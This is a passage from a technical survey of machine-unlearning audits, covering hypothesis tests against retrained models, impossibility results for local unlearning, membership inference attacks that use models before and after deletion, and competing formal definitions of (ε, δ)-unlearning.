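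Perturbed Newton has an additional gap because its proof overestimates how far the corrected parameters are from their target. Sarmasarkar's team chose the data to make this distance as large as possible, but it reached only 22% of the proven limit. When ε is large, it grows roughly with the square of the distance, so an overestimate of this size can make ε up to about 20 times too large. For a logistic loss, the distance was about 0.003% of the limit, and the audit's bound was zero.

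*Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* gives a related reason why attacks have little success on strongly convex problems. All the methods approach the same minimum of the loss, so their models behave alike, and attacks designed for networks that memorise their data are less effective. But similar behaviour does not guarantee a small ε, as the linear model with its telltale weight 7 showed.

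## Is a retrained model the right comparison?

Unlearning is defined by distance from retraining, so the ε an auditor finds depends on how the reference models were retrained. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, argue that this makes the usual test too strict. Suppose two engineers retrain a network on the same retain set, one with batches of 128 images and the other with 256. Neither network has seen the forget set, but the two procedures produce slightly different distributions of models. With enough models, a sensitive test will detect the difference and count it as a failure to forget.

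The group confirmed this with a small network for CIFAR-10 and a forget set of ten random images. They produced 5,000 models with each procedure and split them into ten sets, so each test compared 500 models with 500 others. The reference models trained on the retain set for ten passes in batches of 128. The table shows how often each test flagged a problem at the 5% significance level. The last column comes from a relative test the group proposes instead.

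| Procedure | Any difference from the reference (ε = 0) | Difference beyond ε = 0.1 | Closer to original than to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Random labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Retraining with half the passes | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Retraining in batches of 256 | 100% | 40% | 0% |

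Pruning removes the neurons that respond most strongly to the forget set. SSD weakens parameters that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set. The random-label method trains the model on the forget-set images with random labels, then on the retain set.

At ε = 0.1, the test flagged models retrained with half the passes every time, but pruned models only once in ten tests. Flagging the retrained models was strictly correct, because the definition fixes one training algorithm, including its batch size and number of passes. But a rejection can mean either that some influence of the forget set remains or that the two procedures differ in a harmless way.

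Ribero and colleagues suggest that an ideal test would compare the unlearned models with every distribution that retraining could produce under any training procedure, and reject only if none matched. Nobody has a practical test of this kind. The test would also have to limit which procedures are allowed, because someone who had the original model could write a "training procedure" that outputs that model's parameters.

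### The hockey-stick divergence

The tests at ε = 0.1 use a distance that matches the definition of unlearning exactly. For two distributions P and Q and a number γ of at least 1, the *hockey-stick divergence* is

$$\mathrm{HS}_\gamma(P\,\|\,Q)=\sup_R\,\bigl(P[R]-\gamma\,Q[R]\bigr).$$

The set R that gives the largest value contains every outcome at least γ times as likely under P as under Q. The divergence also equals the average over Q of max(t − γ, 0), where t is the likelihood ratio of P to Q. Its name comes from the graph of this function, which is flat up to γ and then rises.

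To connect it to unlearning, set γ = $e^{\varepsilon}$ and move one term of the definition's first inequality to the other side. The inequality then says that $\Pr_r[R]-e^{\varepsilon}\Pr_u[R]$ is at most δ for every R, so its largest value must be at most δ. The second inequality works the same way with the distributions reversed. A method therefore satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning exactly when

$$\max\bigl\{\mathrm{HS}_{e^{\varepsilon}}(P_r\,\|\,P_u),\;\mathrm{HS}_{e^{\varepsilon}}(P_u\,\|\,P_r)\bigr\}\le\delta .$$

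The left side is the smallest δ that works at a given ε. For two bell curves one standard deviation apart, it is 0.38 at ε = 0, 0.13 at ε = 1 and 0.02 at ε = 2, and it reaches 10⁻⁵ at ε = 4.38. A single attack gives a lower bound on this δ, equal to the true positive rate minus $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false positive rate. With an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 40%, any guarantee with ε = 1 would need a δ of at least 0.60 − 2.72 × 0.05 ≈ 0.46. Ribero and colleagues test the case δ = 0, in which both divergences must be zero.

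### Estimating the divergence with kernels

Since nobody knows the true distributions, the test has to learn from samples which outcomes belong in R. It has four steps.

1. Use some of the samples to estimate how many times as likely each outcome is under P as under Q. The estimate relies on a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two outcomes are. It is high near samples from P and low near samples from Q, and a penalty keeps it smooth.
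2. On the other samples, find the share from P whose estimated ratio is at least $e^{\varepsilon}$. Subtract $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the corresponding share from Q.
3. Repeat this with five kernel widths, six strengths of the penalty and both orders of P and Q, and combine the results into one number.
4. Shuffle the labels "P" and "Q" among the samples many times and recompute that number each time. Reject if the real value is higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones.

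The first two steps amount to building an attack and measuring its error rates. Shuffling also solves a problem from the NeurIPS competition, where searching for the best threshold inflated ε. Each shuffle repeats the whole search, so the search cannot raise the false alarm rate above 5% when the distributions are identical. But two distributions can differ and still satisfy the definition at ε = 0.1. Shuffling does not reproduce that situation, so the theorem behind it does not guarantee a 5% false alarm rate there.

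The group also tried the test on six algorithms that were meant to be differentially private but contained errors. With 500 samples from each distribution, it caught one faulty averaging algorithm in every trial, while an existing tester caught it in 7%. It did much worse on a faulty version of a method for answering a stream of queries, with a detection rate of only 17.5% at 5,000 samples. Ribero (2026) nevertheless presents this case as a success in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, because the test found violations with a few thousand samples where earlier techniques needed millions.

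### Closer to the retrained model or to the original?

The relative test compares three distributions instead of two. Its null hypothesis is that the unlearned models are at least as close to the retrained models as to the original ones, and rejecting it is evidence that unlearning failed. The test measures closeness by the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which is the largest gap between a function's averages under two distributions, over a class of smooth functions. The auditor estimates the squared MMD by adding the average similarities within each of the two groups of samples and subtracting twice the average similarity between the groups. The test divides the difference between the unlearned models' estimated squared distances to the retrained and original models by the standard error of that difference.

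Both altered versions of retraining passed every time, as intended. Of the four unlearning methods, only the random-labels method passed. Ribero and colleagues caution that they used simplified versions of these methods, so the results are not a ranking.

The relative test removes the false alarms but no longer limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose a photograph's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 4 for original models, 0 for retrained models and 1.9 for unlearned models. The unlearned models pass because they are slightly closer to the retrained models than to the original ones. But the gap of 1.9 standard deviations between unlearned and retrained models corresponds to an ε of about 9.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A method that overshoots to −5 would also pass, because −5 is closer to 0 than to 4.

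The test can also fail a method that leaves almost no trace of the forgotten data. If a photograph barely affected training, the original models might be centred on 0.1, the retrained ones on 0 and the unlearned ones on 0.08. With enough samples, the test will reject this method, although its ε is only about 0.27 at the same δ. Something similar may have happened with pruning and SSD, which always failed the relative test but rarely differed detectably from retraining at ε = 0.1. Their forget set had only ten images, so the original and retrained models may have been very similar.

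The relative test uses MMD because the group does not yet have the statistical theory for a three-way hockey-stick test. Even the theory for the MMD test assumes that the unlearned distribution differs from the other two, so it does not cover perfect unlearning.

### Methods that cannot match retraining

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, prove that *local* unlearning methods cannot match retraining in general. These methods adjust a model using only the slope of the loss on the forget set. The simplest example is training in reverse on that set. The problem arises when training happens in stages, as it does for language models, because a local method has no information about the order of the stages.

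The proof considers two linear models that train on the same two datasets in opposite orders. Each stage fits the new data while penalising movement away from the previous parameters, so the models end up with different parameters. Both then train in reverse on the same forget set. If Δ₀ is the difference between their parameters at the start, the difference after t steps is

$$\Delta_t=\left(I+\tfrac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}X\right)^{t}\Delta_0,$$

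where the rows of X are the k forgotten examples and η is the step size. Every step enlarges the difference in the directions those examples cover. If a step multiplies it by 1.1, a difference of 0.1 grows to about 12 after 50 steps. The models' predictions on new data also move apart exponentially, so at most one model can stay close to a fixed retrained target. Giving each model its own retrained target would not help for long, because the distance between those targets is fixed.

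The theorem describes the long-run effect of reverse training, but engineers stop early because too much of it ruins a model. Yu and colleagues therefore tested the early steps on Llama and Qwen language models with about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in four stages: following instructions, learning facts about invented authors, solving mathematics problems and refusing unsafe requests. They placed the refusal stage first, second, third or last. They then made the models unlearn the refusals with reverse training or one of two gentler variants.

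The order of the training stages affected unlearning within a few steps. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of reverse training lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 if the refusal stage had come first, but by only 2.9 if it had come last. For the largest Llama and Qwen models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points between orders. In a smaller experiment, a model unlearned one wording of an unsafe answer. It also became less likely to give the same answer in different words under two of the six training orders, but not under the other four.

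These experiments show that the same local method can have very different effects on models trained on the same data, so it is implausible that the method matches retraining for all of them. The experiments did not compare the models with retrained ones or estimate ε.

The result does not cover methods that use the retain set, prepare for deletion during training or come with a certificate, so it leaves out fine-tuning, SCRUB and most of the leading competition entries. The theorem does not justify Ribero's much broader summary that a model can never perfectly forget by adjusting its current settings unless it retraces its original training. If the loss has a single lowest point, ordinary training on the retain set approaches that point from any starting parameters. *Descent-to-Delete* relies on this fact.

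### A game in which retraining scores perfectly

Attack scores can also mislead by rating retraining as imperfect. For example, this happens when a score compares the forgotten images with the test images as groups and the forgotten images are harder. *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) solves this problem with a game borrowed from cryptography. The final version appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 as *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*.

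The auditor randomly splits the data into a retain set, a forget set F and a test set T of the same size as F. A model trains on the retain set and F, then unlearns F. The attacker receives this model and examples that all come from either F or T, and guesses which set they came from. The attacker's *advantage* is the difference between how often it guesses F when the examples come from F and how often it guesses F when they come from T, averaged over all possible splits.

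Nobody can run every split, so Tu and colleagues propose a *swap test* with only two. In the second, F and T trade places: the model trains on the retain set and T, then unlearns T. Write $p_1$ for the rate of "forgotten" answers in the first split and $p_2$ for the rate in the second. The advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv}=\tfrac12\,\bigl|\,[p_1(F)-p_1(T)]+[p_2(T)-p_2(F)]\,\bigr| .$$

Suppose the attacker tests retrained models and answers "forgotten" for 60% of F and 50% of T, because the images in F are harder. Retraining uses only the retain set, which is the same in both splits, so these rates do not change after the swap. The first bracket is +10 percentage points, the second is −10, and the advantage is zero. Now suppose a weaker unlearning method gives 75% for F and 50% for T in the first split, and 65% for T and 60% for F in the second. The brackets are then +25 and +5 points, and the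 advantage is 15 points.

Two unrelated splits would not work, because an attacker could win every time without looking at the model. The attacker could memorise which images are in the forget set in both splits and which are in the test set in both, then keep drawing examples until one of those images appears. Even retraining would then get the worst possible score.

Tu and colleagues define *unlearning quality* as 1 minus the largest advantage any efficient attacker can achieve. Retraining always scores 1, but a bad method can also score 1, because the swap test is a balanced form of the held-out comparison and does not detect damage that does not depend on the forgotten examples.

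### What a guarantee implies about advantage

A small ε limits the advantage. Adding the two inequalities for error rates gives

$$\mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{FNR}\ge\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1+e^{\varepsilon}},$$

which limits how well anyone can tell unlearned models from retrained ones. Tu and colleagues apply this limit twice, once for examples from F and once for examples from T, and obtain

$$\mathrm{Adv}\le 2\left(1-\frac{2-2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right).$$

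At δ = 0, the limit is about 0.10 for ε = 0.1 and 0.92 for ε = 1. It reaches 1 at ε = log 3 ≈ 1.10. No advantage can exceed 1, so the limit is uninformative for larger ε.

A more direct argument, which they do not use, gives a tighter limit at δ = 0. As in the held-out comparison, the unlearned models from the two splits are within 2ε of each other, so the advantage can be at most

$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}-1}{e^{2\varepsilon}+1},$$

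which is 0.76 at ε = 1 and always stays below 1. Solving for ε turns a measured advantage into a lower bound, $\varepsilon\ge\frac12\log\frac{1+\mathrm{Adv}}{1-\mathrm{Adv}}$. An advantage of 0.5 gives ε ≥ 0.55.

### Do the scores follow a known budget?

To check whether their score follows the privacy budget, Tu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 image classifiers with differential privacy, which gives each network a known ε. They used ε values of 50, 150 and 600 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and also trained classifiers without differential privacy. A differentially private model satisfies a guarantee without unlearning, so a good measure should fall as ε rises even without an unlearning method.

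The table shows three measures for models that had not been through unlearning. Higher values are supposed to mean better unlearning. The last measure comes from an earlier test that swaps the labels of two classes before training and checks whether the model still confuses them after unlearning.

| ε during training | Unlearning quality | 1 − attack AUC | Label-confusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
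| 50 | 0.972 | 0.451 | 0.749 |
| 150 | 0.960 | 0.433 | 0.720 |
| 600 | 0.932 | 0.454 | 0.717 |
| No differential privacy | 0.587 | 0.380 | 0.005 |

Unlearning quality and the label-confusion score both fell steadily here as ε rose, while the AUC measure rose between ε = 150 and ε = 600. Tu and colleagues criticise the label-confusion score because it sometimes rose with ε for unlearned models, such as from 0.925 to 0.953 for reverse training when ε rose from 50 to 150. That evidence is weaker, because the ε used in training does not give the ε of a model that an unlearning method has since changed. A clearer fault is that SSD had a higher label-confusion score than retraining at all three finite budgets. Retraining had the highest unlearning quality throughout, at 0.993 to 0.998.

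The experiment shows a trend but does not test the theorem. All the budgets are far above 1.10, where the theorem gives no meaningful limit. Each budget also covers only one example, while the forget set contained a tenth of the training images and would have a much larger ε as a group.

The attacks were also weak. Even with no unlearning, a model trained without differential privacy had a quality of 0.587, or an advantage of 0.413, which implies only ε ≥ 0.44. Tu and colleagues attribute this partly to the available attacks, which test one example at a time. They kept the best of four attacks, none of which was U-LiRA or RULI.

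SSD had the highest unlearning quality of any method except retraining, yet it failed the relative test every time. The two experiments used different versions of SSD and forget sets of very different sizes. They also measured different things, since a method can make it hard to tell which images were forgotten and still leave its models closer to the original model than to a retrained one.

### Why a large p-value is not a small ε

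Two benchmarks for language models, TOFU and MUSE, compare unlearned models with retrained ones without estimating ε. Maini, Feng and colleagues built TOFU in 2024 around questions about invented authors. For each question, it computes the ratio of the probabilities a model gives to wrong and correct answers. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of these ratios for the unlearned and retrained models. TOFU reports the test's p-value as "forget quality" and counts higher values as better.

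A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two distributions are identical. It depends on the number of scores as well as the size of the gap. With 50 scores from each model, a gap of 12 percentage points gives a p-value of about 0.86. With 5,000 scores from each, the same gap gives about 10⁻³¹. The larger sample provides much stronger evidence that the distributions differ, but it doesn't change the size of the gap or any ε the gap implies.

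The test can also miss a rare but revealing outcome. Suppose an auditor scores one example on 400 unlearned and 400 retrained models. Sixteen unlearned models have scores higher than any retrained model's, and the other 384 are spread exactly like the retrained scores. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 4 percentage points, and the p-value is about 0.9. But an attack that labels a model "unlearned" only when it has one of those high scores makes no false positives in this sample. If the auditor had chosen the attack's threshold in advance, the 95% lower bound on ε would be about 0.9. If the observed rates were exact, no finite ε would hold at any δ below 0.04.

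A large p-value can also come from a poorly chosen statistic. Ribero and colleagues used several statistics to compare the same pruned and retrained models, and MMD always detected a difference while KALE never did. TOFU is also limited because it pools scores from different questions. If unlearning swapped the ratios of two questions, the pooled distribution would stay the same.

MUSE, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, reports a relative attack score instead:

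$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

The attack is meant to distinguish forgotten text from text the model never saw, and a score near zero counts as good. Unlike a p-value, this score becomes more precise with more data without being pushed towards failure. But AUC averages over all thresholds and can hide the fact that a few people have no protection. Suppose an attack recognises 1% of forgotten texts with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, while the retrained AUC is 0.5. The unlearned AUC is 0.505, so the relative score is only 1%, although no finite ε fits those error rates at any δ below 0.01. Tu and colleagues also warn that simply correcting an attack score by its value on retrained models can produce pathological results.

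### The case for keeping retraining

Most of these alternatives still depend on retraining. The relative test, TOFU and MUSE all need retrained models, and Tu and colleagues designed their score so that retraining would get a perfect score. Retraining is hard to replace because it produces a useful model that the forget set cannot have influenced.

An auditor can also avoid many of the false alarms. Ribero and colleagues changed the batch size and the number of passes on purpose, but if the reference models follow the original training recipe exactly, with only the forget set removed, a genuine retraining run will match them. An unlearning method may still differ harmlessly, for example by making extra passes over the retain set, but the auditor could give the reference models the same extra passes.

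The held-out comparison can help interpret any remaining difference. With ℓ1-sparse unlearning, for example, RULI's efficacy test succeeded far more often than its leakage test, which suggests most of the detectable change came from the method rather than the forgotten image. Such a change may still matter to someone who wants to hide that a deletion took place.

Retraining is a much less practical standard for a language model whose training history is unknown. Yu and colleagues argue that these models need a new definition of unlearning, because an auditor who doesn't know the order of the training stages cannot reproduce the model that unlearning is supposed to match.

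## What if the attacker sees both models, or targets data that was kept?

The definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning covers an attacker who has only the unlearned model and targets only the forget set. But someone who queried a company's model before and after a deletion has answers from both models, and may also want to learn about people whose data was kept. Even a method with an ε of zero can expose both these people and those whose data was deleted.

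### How two harmless releases can reveal a record

Suppose a company publishes the exact total of its employees' salaries, deletes Alice's record at her request, and publishes the new total. Recomputing the total is perfect retraining, so ε is zero. But anyone can get Alice's salary by subtracting the new total from the old one.

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker needs the outputs from both before and after a deletion to learn the deleted record. An algorithm ignores its data and outputs a random string of bits, z. When someone deletes a record x, the algorithm flips the bits of z wherever x has a 1. If z is 1010 and x is 0110, the new output is 1100. Each output alone is uniformly random, so the output after deletion has the same distribution as if the algorithm had been rerun without x. But anyone who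 has both outputs can recover x, because they differ exactly where x has a 1.

The definition misses this because its inequalities cover sets of single models. A limit on what both releases reveal needs an inequality about sets of pairs. Write M₀ for the original model and M₁ for the model released after the deletion. The pair has a budget of ε if, for every set R of pairs,

$$\Pr[(M_0,M_1)\in R\mid S\text{ joined and left}]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[(M_0,M_1)\in R\mid S\text{ never joined}]+\delta ,$$

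and the same holds with the two histories swapped. Assume that the company releases a second model in both histories.

If the company retrains with fresh randomness, the retrained model M₁ is independent of the original model M₀ and has the same distribution whether or not M₀ was trained on S. M₁ therefore cancels from the likelihood ratio. The budget for the pair equals the budget for M₀ alone, measured against a model trained without S, so retraining does not reduce the privacy loss from releasing M₀.

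The second model still helps most real attackers. The likelihood ratio assumes an attacker who knows every other record and could retrain the model themselves. An outsider who doesn't know the other salaries learns little from the first total alone, but can use the second as a baseline.

### Attacks on deleted data

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the membership inference attack that uses both models. The attacker trains shadow models, deletes one example at a time and retrains. The attacker then records the class probabilities that the models before and after deletion give for each deleted example, and for examples that neither model saw. A simple classifier is trained to distinguish deleted examples from unseen ones, using either the two sets of probabilities side by side or their differences.

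The table compares this attack with an ordinary one on the original model. The values are AUCs, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Every deletion used full retraining, so the unlearned model's ε was zero.

| Data and model | Original model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|
| Income records, decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Instagram check-ins, logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet network | 0.630 | 0.881 |
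| Handwritten digits, small network | 0.496 | 0.511 |

Chen and colleagues report no ε, but their AUC implies a lower bound on it. If two distributions satisfy the privacy inequalities with δ = 0, no attack can have an AUC above $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. The decision tree's AUC of 0.882, if exact, therefore implies an ε of at least 2.0 between model pairs from a history in which the target was trained on and then deleted, and pairs from a history in which someone else was instead. If the comparison is with a history in which nobody joined and left, the bound is half that, about 1.0.

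The attack was weaker when many people's data was deleted at once, because the deletions had overlapping effects on the model. For the logistic regression, the AUC fell from 0.972 for a single deletion to 0.842 when 0.2% of the examples were deleted together. The attack was also weaker against a system that split the data among several models and averaged their predictions. Training both logistic regressions with differential privacy at ε = 4.64 reduced the AUC to about 0.52. Publishing only the most likely class and its probability barely weakened the attack.

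*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) objects that legal compliance typically requires a company to take the original model offline immediately after the update, so an attacker cannot compare the two models. This protects people whose records nobody had queried the original model about before the deletion. But an attacker can query a public model at any time and store the answers, as Chen and colleagues note, and overwriting the model does not erase those stored answers.

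### The privacy onion effect

A deletion can also expose people who never asked for one, even if the attacker sees only the new model. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) used LiRA to measure how easily an attacker could recognise each CIFAR-10 training image. They then removed the 5,000 most vulnerable images and retrained on the other 45,000.

At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the attack originally identified 1.5% of all training images, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that were later kept. Removing the outliers made more of the kept images vulnerable, and the attack then identified 0.6% of them. Removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 that were hardest to attack, had no such effect.

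Carlini and colleagues ruled out measurement noise, the smaller dataset, duplicate images and freed-up memory in the network as explanations. Their experiments suggest that an unusual image stands out less when the training set contains similar ones. Removing ten carefully chosen images raised the attack's accuracy on one target from 66% to 81%. At δ = 0, these accuracies imply lower bounds of 0.66 and 1.45 on the target's ε.

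An attacker could exploit this by arranging deletions to target a chosen person, but the effect was uneven. For ten randomly chosen targets, removing the 25 most influential images raised the attack's advantage over guessing by only 8 percentage points on average.

These experiments used full retraining, so unlearning was perfect by definition. The definition allows the harm because it compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, which exposes the remaining people just as much.

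### Do retained examples keep their original budget?

If the company trained the original model with differential privacy, it promised everyone in the data a particular ε. Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, test whether that promise survives unlearning. They propose two criteria, both based on the ratio of an attack's true positive rate to its false positive rate for each example:

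- For a forgotten example, the ratio should be lower after unlearning than before.
- For a retained example, the ratio should stay within the limit set by the original ε.

The first criterion is weak because any decrease meets it. The second is more useful because it sets a separate privacy budget for people whose data was kept.

Running LiRA separately for each example takes hundreds of shadow models, so Gu and colleagues developed A-LiRA, an attack that needs less computation. The attacker trains one shadow model with the example and one without it, then flips, rotates and shifts the image to make 100 versions, and fits a bell curve to each model's scores on them. On CIFAR-10, A-LiRA took 0.53 GPU hours per example, compared with 4.76 for LiRA, and had almost the same AUC (0.703 and 0.706). A-LiRA uses the variation in one model's scores across versions of an image in place of the variation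 between training runs, and the attack will be weaker if this is a poor substitute.

The audit used 500 models, each trained on a random half of the data, and three heuristic unlearning methods, including SSD. Most forgotten images became safer in models trained without differential privacy, but a few became easier to recognise. In differentially private models, all the forgotten images became safer. But at ε = 2, all three methods pushed some retained images over the limit. They pushed more over it when the forget set contained the riskiest images. The problem appeared to shrink with a larger budget.

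Such violations are possible in principle because many unlearning methods use the retain set again. SSD, for example, uses it to choose which parameters to weaken, and adds no noise to hide what this reveals. If a method used only the private model and a forget set chosen without looking at the retained data, post-processing would preserve everyone else's privacy guarantee.

The measured violations are less convincing. Gu and colleagues sometimes compare the ratio with ε and sometimes compare its logarithm with ε. At ε = 2, the correct limit on the ratio is $e^2$, or about 7.4, so an image with a ratio of 3 would count as a violation only under the first comparison. They also leave out δ and give no confidence intervals.

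Only about 250 models trained on each image, and about 250 did not. With so few models, tens of thousands of images and a threshold chosen to work best for each image, some images will cross the limit by chance. An auditor should therefore also count how many images cross it before unlearning, when the proof for the original training guarantees that none truly do.

### Using both models against retained data

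An attacker can also use both models to identify retained examples. Chen and colleagues tried this after deleting one example and found AUCs below 0.6, because both models had trained on the retained data and produced similar outputs for it.

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, use that stability to tell retained images from unseen ones. They suggest that when a model loses part of its training data, its confidence stays steady on images it has memorised but shifts more on unseen images. Their attack measures the change in the probability of the correct label and applies a likelihood-ratio test like LiRA's. The attacker can be a user who requests a deletion and then queries the model again to check that it happened.

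The group also states a theorem that a second model adds information exactly when these changes are distributed differently for retained and unseen data. This claim is too strong, because the changes could differ in this way even if the unlearned model's outputs were a fixed function of the original's, in which case the second model would add no information beyond the first.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to sort examples into forgotten, retained and unseen, using the probability that both models give the correct label. On TinyImageNet with full retraining, the classifier's overall F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 92.5%. On CINIC-10, a harder case, it was 59.3%, well above the 33% expected from guessing.

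An older attack recognised 72% of retained TinyImageNet images as training data using only the original model, and 86% using only the retrained model. The new attack recognised 95% using both models. Fu and colleagues interpret the increase as evidence that unlearning exposes retained data. But they give no false positive rates for this comparison, and an attack that labelled every image "retained" would score 100%, so we can't calculate a change in ε from these percentages.

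Differential privacy nearly defeated the attack in a test with a small network on CIFAR-10. At ε = 5, the overall F1 score fell from 62.9% to 34.6%, but the network's test accuracy also fell, from 68% to 50%.

### Definitions that protect the undeleted

Cohen and colleagues show that even perfect retraining can expose the data of people who stay. For example, the median of 3, 5, 8, 9 and 12 is 8. If the person with 12 leaves and the algorithm reports the lower of the two middle values, the new median is 5, so the deletion reveals another person's number.

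Publishing an exact median is not private to begin with, so the group also constructed a task that an algorithm can perform with differential privacy until deletions begin. The dataset contains people's records and some blank tokens, and the number of tokens determines which batch of questions from a fixed list the algorithm must answer. One batch of noisy answers reveals little, but an attacker who owns the tokens can delete them in stages, forcing the algorithm to answer a new batch each time. Together, the answers let the attacker reconstruct almost all the records, even if the tokens are a tiny share of the data. The task is artificial, but it proves that protecting the first release, however strongly, cannot make retraining safe for every task.

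The group's alternative definition, *undeleted-safe*, requires that a simulator given only the first output and the deleted values can imitate all the later outputs, so deletions reveal nothing more about the people who remain. An algorithm meets this requirement if it publishes a sum with noise once and then subtracts each deleted value from the published total. The subtraction exposes the person who leaves, but the noise still protects everyone else. The group accepts that exposure because the person chose to delete the data.

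Auditing this definition is difficult. A hypothesis test can show that one proposed simulator fails, but the definition requires only that some simulator works.

Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, protect both groups by imposing two separate requirements. Outputs after a deletion must depend only on the surviving data, and the whole sequence of outputs must be differentially private, so that adding or removing any single update barely changes it. A person who joins and leaves accounts for two updates, so their guarantee is weaker. They show that algorithms for sums, histograms and some kinds of clustering can meet both requirements with little or no more error than privacy alone requires, but they don't give one for neural networks.

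### Which budgets to report

A full account would report at least four budgets. The table gives the two hypotheses an attack would test for each one. The last column assumes that a company trains with differential privacy at ε = 1 and δ = 0, deletes one person's data, and retrains the same way with fresh randomness.

| Person at risk | Models the attacker sees | Null hypothesis | Alternative hypothesis | Highest possible ε |
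|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Unlearned only | The model trained on the person's data, then unlearned it | The model was retrained without it | 0 |
| Deleted | Both | The person joined and left | The person never joined | 1 |
| Retained | Unlearned only | The person was in the data throughout | The person was never in it | 1 |
| Retained | Both | The person was in the data throughout | The person was never in it | 2 |

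The last value is 2 because both models were trained on the retained person's data, and their budgets add up. After ten such deletions, if an attacker had kept all 11 models, the limit would be 11 for someone whose data stayed in the training set throughout. It would still be 1 for someone whose data the company deleted after the first release.

To test the two budgets for people whose data was kept, an auditor would train models with and without a chosen person's data and run the same deletions on both. The reference models then go through unlearning too, so the audit doesn't need a retrained model for comparison. But testing each person separately would require many more training runs than auditing only the forget set.

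## What can the estimate prove or disprove about a formal guarantee?

A certificate gives an upper bound on ε. If an attack yields a lower bound above it, the certificate is false. This must be an audit lower bound, because a plug-in estimate has no stated chance of error and so can neither refute nor confirm a claim on its own. For example, the attack on the age-estimating model had a plug-in estimate of 1.39, but with 100 models of each kind it could not refute a claim of ε = 1.

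A rejection applies to the software the auditor ran. The theorem behind the certificate may still be true, because engineers can run a method outside the theorem's conditions, as happened with the Newton update, or make a mistake in the code. Even rounding can matter. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) builds image classifiers from fixed features and a final layer with an exact formula. It deletes a person's images by subtracting them from stored sums and solving the formula again, and it proves that this gives exactly the retrained model, so ε is zero. In 2,400 test deletions, the result matched retraining up to rounding error. But the theorem assumes exact arithmetic. An attacker who knew all the other data and read the weights to the last digit might notice a rounding difference, and the software would then have an infinite ε at δ = 0.

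### Why a low bound cannot confirm a claim

A lower bound of zero is compatible with any ε, because a stronger attack may succeed where this one failed, no matter how many models were trained for the estimate.

An audit can also miss rare failures. Suppose a program should retrain from scratch, but a bug makes it return the original model once in 1,000 runs. An auditor who runs it 512 times has a 60% chance of never seeing the failure. If retraining could never produce that original model, the program violates every guarantee with δ = 10⁻⁵, however large ε is. To be 95% sure that such failures are rarer than 10⁻⁵, the auditor would need about 300,000 runs without one, and would also have to know how to recognize a failure.

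A proof can cover every outcome at once, but only for methods simple enough to analyse. The classifiers built by Bhattacharjee's group were 49% accurate on CIFAR-10 with hand-designed features. They reached 98% with features from a large pretrained network, but in that case the proof does not cover the data used to train the network.

### Five versions of the guarantee

The estimated lower bound and the proven upper bound must also refer to the same definition of unlearning. Papers use at least five definitions, which differ in the deletion requests they cover and in what the unlearned model has to resemble. A method that ignores its input and always returns the same untrained network satisfies some of these definitions perfectly and fails the others.

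| Version | Requests covered | What the unlearned model must resemble | Always returning an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS Unlearning Competition | One dataset and one forget set | A retrained model | Fails |
| Guo and colleagues | Every dataset and every single example | A retrained model | Fails |
| Neel and colleagues | Every dataset and every sequence of additions and deletions | A retrained model, as published | Fails |
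| Sekhari and colleagues | Every dataset and every forget set up to a stated size | The same method's output when there is nothing to delete | Passes with ε = 0 |
| Koloskova and colleagues | Every dataset and every forget set | The output of some procedure that never uses the forget set | Passes with ε = 0 |

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, compare two runs of the unlearning algorithm. One trains on all the data and then deletes S. The other trains without S and then receives an empty deletion request. Writing T for whatever statistics the company stores about its data, the definition requires

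$$U(S,\,A(D),\,T(D))\;\approx_{\varepsilon,\delta}\;U(\varnothing,\,A(D\setminus S),\,T(D\setminus S)),$$

where the symbol in the middle stands for the usual pair of inequalities. Because both sides are outputs of U, any harmless change that U makes to every model cancels out. The untrained network passes if U also returns it for an empty request. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) gives a variant that fails. It returns one fixed output when the request is empty and a different fixed output otherwise. Neither output contains anyone's data, but together they reveal whether a deletion took place.

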